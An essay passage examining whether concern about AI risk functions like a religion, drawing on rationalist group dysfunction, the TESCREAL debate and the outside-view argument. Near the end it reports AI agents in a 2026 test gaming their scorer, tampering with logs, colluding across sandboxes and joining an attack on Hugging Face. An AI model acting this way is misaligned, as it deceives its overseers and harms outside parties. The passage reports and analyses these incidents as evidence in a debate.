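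The author's proposed mechanism is that people who believe they may help prevent the end of the world will feel and act much like believers in a religious apocalypse, because supernatural beliefs don't occupy a separate part of the brain. This effect on behaviour can be tested without settling whether the catastrophe is likely. If the author is right, people should give up more for the cause after they come to hold the belief. The test needs care because, as another commenter observed, LessWrong attracts American libertarians who work in or near technology, and they might resemble one another anyway. The commenter suggested asking how the Sequences would change a 35-year-old Brazilian schoolteacher compared with a 22-year-old English computer science student, but nobody has reported an answer.

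### What went wrong in particular groups

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025) provides better evidence about mechanisms. Brennan interviewed ten people connected to various groups in or near the rationalist community, and also spoke to people who knew the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend, so Brennan had unusual access and also an obvious stake in the story. Brennan calls the groups "dysfunctional" to avoid arguments about what counts as a cult.

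Brennan gives most attention to three groups. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival that built a metaphysical system out of a role-playing game. Leverage Research was an independent research organization where some members came to believe in demons. The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Brennan compares these groups with others that stayed basically healthy, such as Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking.

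Brennan attributes the groups' dysfunction to several causes that worked together. The Sequences seem to promise that people can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and help save humanity, which appeals most to those in serious trouble. Many members of the dysfunctional groups were mentally ill, traumatized, poor or cut off from their families, which made them less able to leave. But vulnerability can't be the whole explanation, since Mike Blume arrived at Benton House depressed, lonely and unemployed, learned to program there, and now works as a programmer.

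Isolation was another cause. Leverage researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organization for meals, therapy and mail. Its research groups also kept secrets from each other. High stakes did damage too, because people who believed humanity's survival depended on them could justify almost any demand.

The most useful finding is that dysfunctional groups spent their time differently from healthier ones. Members of the dysfunctional groups remembered long, tense conversations about psychology and each other, including ten-hour ones about whether eating the last chip showed selfishness, while people at Benton House learned to drive, wrote posts and got jobs. Within Leverage, too, groups with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than those that spent their time examining one another's minds. Because these groups belonged to the same organization,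 it is harder to attribute the difference to rationalism in general. Brennan's explanation is that people pursuing an outside goal can discover that they are wrong, while a conversation about feelings can go on indefinitely.

This meets the test better than any of the comparisons with religion. A person could visit new groups, record how many hours a week members spend discussing each other, and predict which groups will be in trouble in two years. The prediction would also apply outside the community, since Brennan mentions other Bay Area groups with the same obsession. But the evidence is thin. Ten interviews, mostly about groups already known to have gone wrong, can't show how often such groups go wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional".

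Brennan's interviews are also evidence against comparing movements by function alone. Many academics treat the beliefs of abusive groups as secondary to isolation and manipulation, but most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the core problem. The Zizians held an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, in which a person should always escalate when threatened. A man accused of killing a witness against several of them seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog. Brennan admits to speculating about the Zizians, who have no former members to interview. But if the account is right, a functional definition based only on how tightly the group held together would have missed the accused man.

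## Does calling AI risk a religion count against it?

The charge is older than OpenAI. Critics had long mocked the Singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, as "the Rapture of the Nerds". The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as a title in 2012. Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison with religion a serious argument in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb. The talk was a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned in a book of the same name that a self-improving machine could escape human control and destroy humanity.

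Cegłowski called this belief "Religion 2.0". He said committed atheists could have the comforts of faith by imagining that they would build God themselves. In his account, the machine would be omnipotent, omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil, while its believers feel they must act at once, need money, and have four separate routes to immortality. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his talk again in June 2026.

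### Who accuses whom

In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed quickly, wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the suspect had named Yudkowsky as an influence, though the suspect's parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. People who work on AI safety, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Andreessen's accusation is about what warnings may lead people to do, but the attack isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a true warning can also drive someone to violence.

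In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) makes the charge against nearly the opposite group. This "cult of AI" consists mainly of billionaires such as Elon Musk, who want superintelligence as soon as possible and expect it to solve humanity's problems.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the charge against both AI pessimists and accelerationists. Torres grew up evangelical, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later turned against it. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and the dispute between the two sides a "clash of eschatologies" within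 it. In this account, the Singularity takes the place of the Rapture, and freezing the dead takes the place of resurrection.

Ozy Brennan objects that the label hides what people disagree about. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Brennan adds in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful movement.

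Brennan concedes that the camps are somewhat alike, saying that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Torres also believes that any attempt to realize the TESCREAL vision will end in human extinction, so if expecting AI to end humanity were enough to make someone a religious believer, Torres would be one too.

AI has had a literal church, although nobody in these disputes is talking about one. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a religion devoted to AI, closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he announced a revival in 2023, hoping for guidance from machines that see and know everything. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants nobody to build such machines.

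The charge combines three arguments: AI risk looks like a religion, similar predictions have always failed, and the idea comes from Christianity. Each requires different evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

### Does the resemblance matter?

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets out the resemblance in most detail. Ruby Thelot finds six stages in most stories of a world transformed by catastrophe: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are imperfect, technology promises to free us from them, people lose their jobs, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone. Researchers then work out how to give it the right goals, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot concludes that policymakers should be less concerned about the warnings, which are more interesting as "an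 expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

But Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, they would issue a warning, people would panic, survival would be at stake, and everyone would hope for engineers to save them. No sensible government would ignore the orbital calculations just because the story resembled the Book of Revelation. Alexander's example of stepping in front of buses makes the same point.

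The six stages also combine the beliefs of people who disagree, since the promise of freedom from the body comes from optimists and most of the fear comes from pessimists. Thelot describes the cataclysm as necessary for paradise to arrive, but Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and he wants the work stopped. He did write in 2000 that the Singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, so Thelot's story fits his earlier views better than his present ones.

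Alexander's jokes don't fully refute the comparison, because he also held that some movements resemble religions more than others do. AI risk resembles a religion more than road safety does, since discussions of AI include the prospect of an omniscient being and of immortality. Someone who had heard only that a group expected a godlike being would be right to suspect that its evidence was poor.

Further inquiry can remove that suspicion, as an example from Cegłowski's talk shows. He begins with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether the first atomic bomb test would set the atmosphere on fire. As in some religions, a small group with special knowledge was contemplating an apocalypse, but he calls it "a legitimate concern". The physicists analysed the reaction, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. He trusts their answer on the evidence, because they understood the laws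 of nuclear reactions fairly well. Anyone who uses the resemblance to religion as a substitute for that kind of inquiry commits the noncentral fallacy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, gave a similar answer to the talk. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) observes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at "the arguments and the results", though MIRI had many arguments and few results at the time.

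### Have such predictions always failed?

Critics can make a better argument from past failures. Cegłowski distinguishes an inside view, which means judging arguments on their merits, from an outside view, which means considering who is making them and in what setting. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour they may have persuaded you completely, but all your experience indicates that they belong to a cult. He supports the outside view with another essay by Alexander. As a young man, Alexander found one crackpot history after another convincing. He then noticed that they contradicted each other and stopped trusting his feeling of being convinced.

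One effective altruist used a parable to make the argument from track record. A man announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth and may spread across the galaxy. If they don't, they will all die, or worse. The effective altruist thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had the same form, and gave them almost no weight because every past claim of that form had been wrong.

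A reader replied with three warnings that would also have sounded wild. In 1942, a physicist warns that atomic weapons are coming and could end humanity. In January 2020, a doctor warns that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed in giant boats, and a few priests wonder whether a god has returned. The court could fairly point out that the priests had often been wrong before, but the Spanish soon destroyed the empire.

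The critic answered that the relevant class covered only godlike creatures who bring heaven to the prepared and death to everyone else. Another reader thought the Spanish fitted even that description surprisingly well. But the three warnings in the reply are selective too. People remember them because something happened, and the list leaves out doctors who raised false alarms about other outbreaks. The physicist was also only half right, since the weapons were built but did not cause extinction.

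A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is to turn out true. Laplace's rule shows how much the choice of class matters. After s successes in n cases, the rule puts the chance that the next case succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely, which works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. All the counts below are invented.

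| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements of a godlike arrival | 50 | 0 | 1/52, about 2% |
| The same announcements, grouped into five independent traditions | 5 | 0 | 1/7, about 14% |
| Warnings about new weapons, diseases and invaders | 20 | 5 | 6/22, about 27% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The grouping in the middle row matters because Thelot relies on a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse, and most of them come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Forecasts drawn from a few related scriptures amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Also, only survivors can compile such a list, so it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, however great the danger had been.

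Even the lowest figure, 2 per cent, wouldn't support Thelot's advice to policymakers. If officials heard that a dam above a city had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing, they would send engineers. That probability is also too high to fit Cegłowski's partly fair complaint that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities.

A fairer comparison might be with forecasts about AI itself, which were poor for decades. James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research described widespread disappointment among the researchers, and Japan ended its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992 with little to show for the $850 million it had spent. That record justified doubts about anyone's predictions of when machines would become capable, though progress since then has made it out of date. It isn't evidence about whether capable machines would be safe.

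MIRI objected more generally that the outside view would reject every correct claim to be the first at something. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost the bet. MIRI accepted that a claim's oddness counts against it, but only until one has heard the arguments. But Cegłowski worried that very clever people can argue others into anything. More argument can't relieve that worry, though observations might.

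### Does a religious origin discredit the idea?

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of Christian eschatology. If so, people who thought they had left religion behind were still relying on it. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has written a book on how people came to think about human extinction, uses the controversy over Löwith's argument to examine AI.

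Moynihan prefers the answer that Hans Blumenberg gave Löwith in the 1960s. Blumenberg held that people developed the idea of progress themselves, rather than taking it from Christianity, as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and they gradually came to see history as something they made through their own discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to where history was heading, and he thought they stretched a reasonable idea too far in trying to supply one.

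Moynihan finds old theology on both sides of the AI debate. Medieval thinkers such as William of Ockham imagined a God whose power had no limits that humans could understand or predict, and they distinguished what God does from the far wider range of things God could do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between an "aligned" AI, which serves human interests, and an unaligned one. He likens today's accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint.

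Moynihan stresses that none of this makes the danger unreal. An idea's origin discredits it only when people have no other grounds for holding it. Cegłowski's defense of the alchemists provides a good example. They were right that matter consists of tiny particles. Physicists can now turn base metals into gold, although the gold is radioactive, and nobody rejects nuclear physics because alchemists wanted the philosopher's stone.

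Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. In an apocalypse, the moral order of the universe triumphs, and the wicked are judged while the good receive a new world. After extinction, the universe continues with nobody left to care about right and wrong. The best-known story about AI risk, in which a machine turns everyone into paperclips, describes extinction, since nobody is judged or saved. The hope that a well-behaved superintelligence will answer every question and bring history to a happy end is much closer to the Christian millennium. The argument from origin is therefore stronger against the optimists than against the people who fear AI.

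In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, Philip Ball proposes a less spiritual origin for the story of extinction. He argues that the AI industry imposed it, drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and flattering its own genius. A company's interest in looking powerful is a good reason to check what its staff say, but it explains less about the people who leave. Ball's own examples include Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.

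### Is AI risk beyond experiment?

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was a fair criticism in 2016. MIRI admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". But Cegłowski limited his claim to the technology of the time, which has since changed.

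In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit security flaws. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task, according to Ryan Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had isolated in separate sandboxes, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack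 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This bears on an old argument about whether an AI pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and get around obstacles. Bostrom and others had long held that it would. Cegłowski doubted it, citing a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play World of Warcraft. The July agents were far from idle, even though their goal was just to get a good score.

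The test itself may explain part of their behaviour. Readers in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* noted that the tasks told agents to hack, and that the report estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. They also noted that the investigators were limited to seven set questions, could not query the main model involved, and relied on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts. One reader said that people had long predicted such behaviour in outline, but admitted that they had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own chances for the group.

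OpenAI later built a test from the incident to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Measuring a fault and then reducing it looks like ordinary engineering.

These results show that at least some steps in the argument for AI risk can be tested by experiment, contrary to the claim that none can. Agents sometimes ignore their developers' wishes, work together without permission and try to deceive the system that grades them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so one badly designed test can't explain them all.

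The step from there to catastrophe remains untested. The July agents were working toward a better score and seldom seemed to be trying to avoid detection by humans. OpenAI shut down the main model afterwards. Losing control of agents for a week is bad, but it doesn't show that a future system could resist every attempt to stop it, or that it would kill anyone. Nobody can test that safely, so people will have to judge it partly by argument, and Cegłowski's distrust of long chains of reasoning still applies.

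### What the comparison can fairly warn of

Moynihan wants people to watch for old stories distorting a real problem. Someone who expects history to reach a perfect final state may want to lock humanity's values into a machine permanently, before anyone can argue. Moynihan thinks this would be a serious mistake, because people keep revising their values and need to continue. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?*, has a related worry that treating something as sacred "can enable harm". This worry applies as much to people who build superintelligence as to those who want to prevent it.

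The story of a god's arrival can also mislead people about the danger, because it suggests one all-knowing mind and one decisive day. Some researchers instead expect many systems to take over economic life gradually, a duller story that may get less attention. In July 2026, 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, passed notes about how to cheat on a test, and anyone watching for a single godlike machine could have overlooked this.
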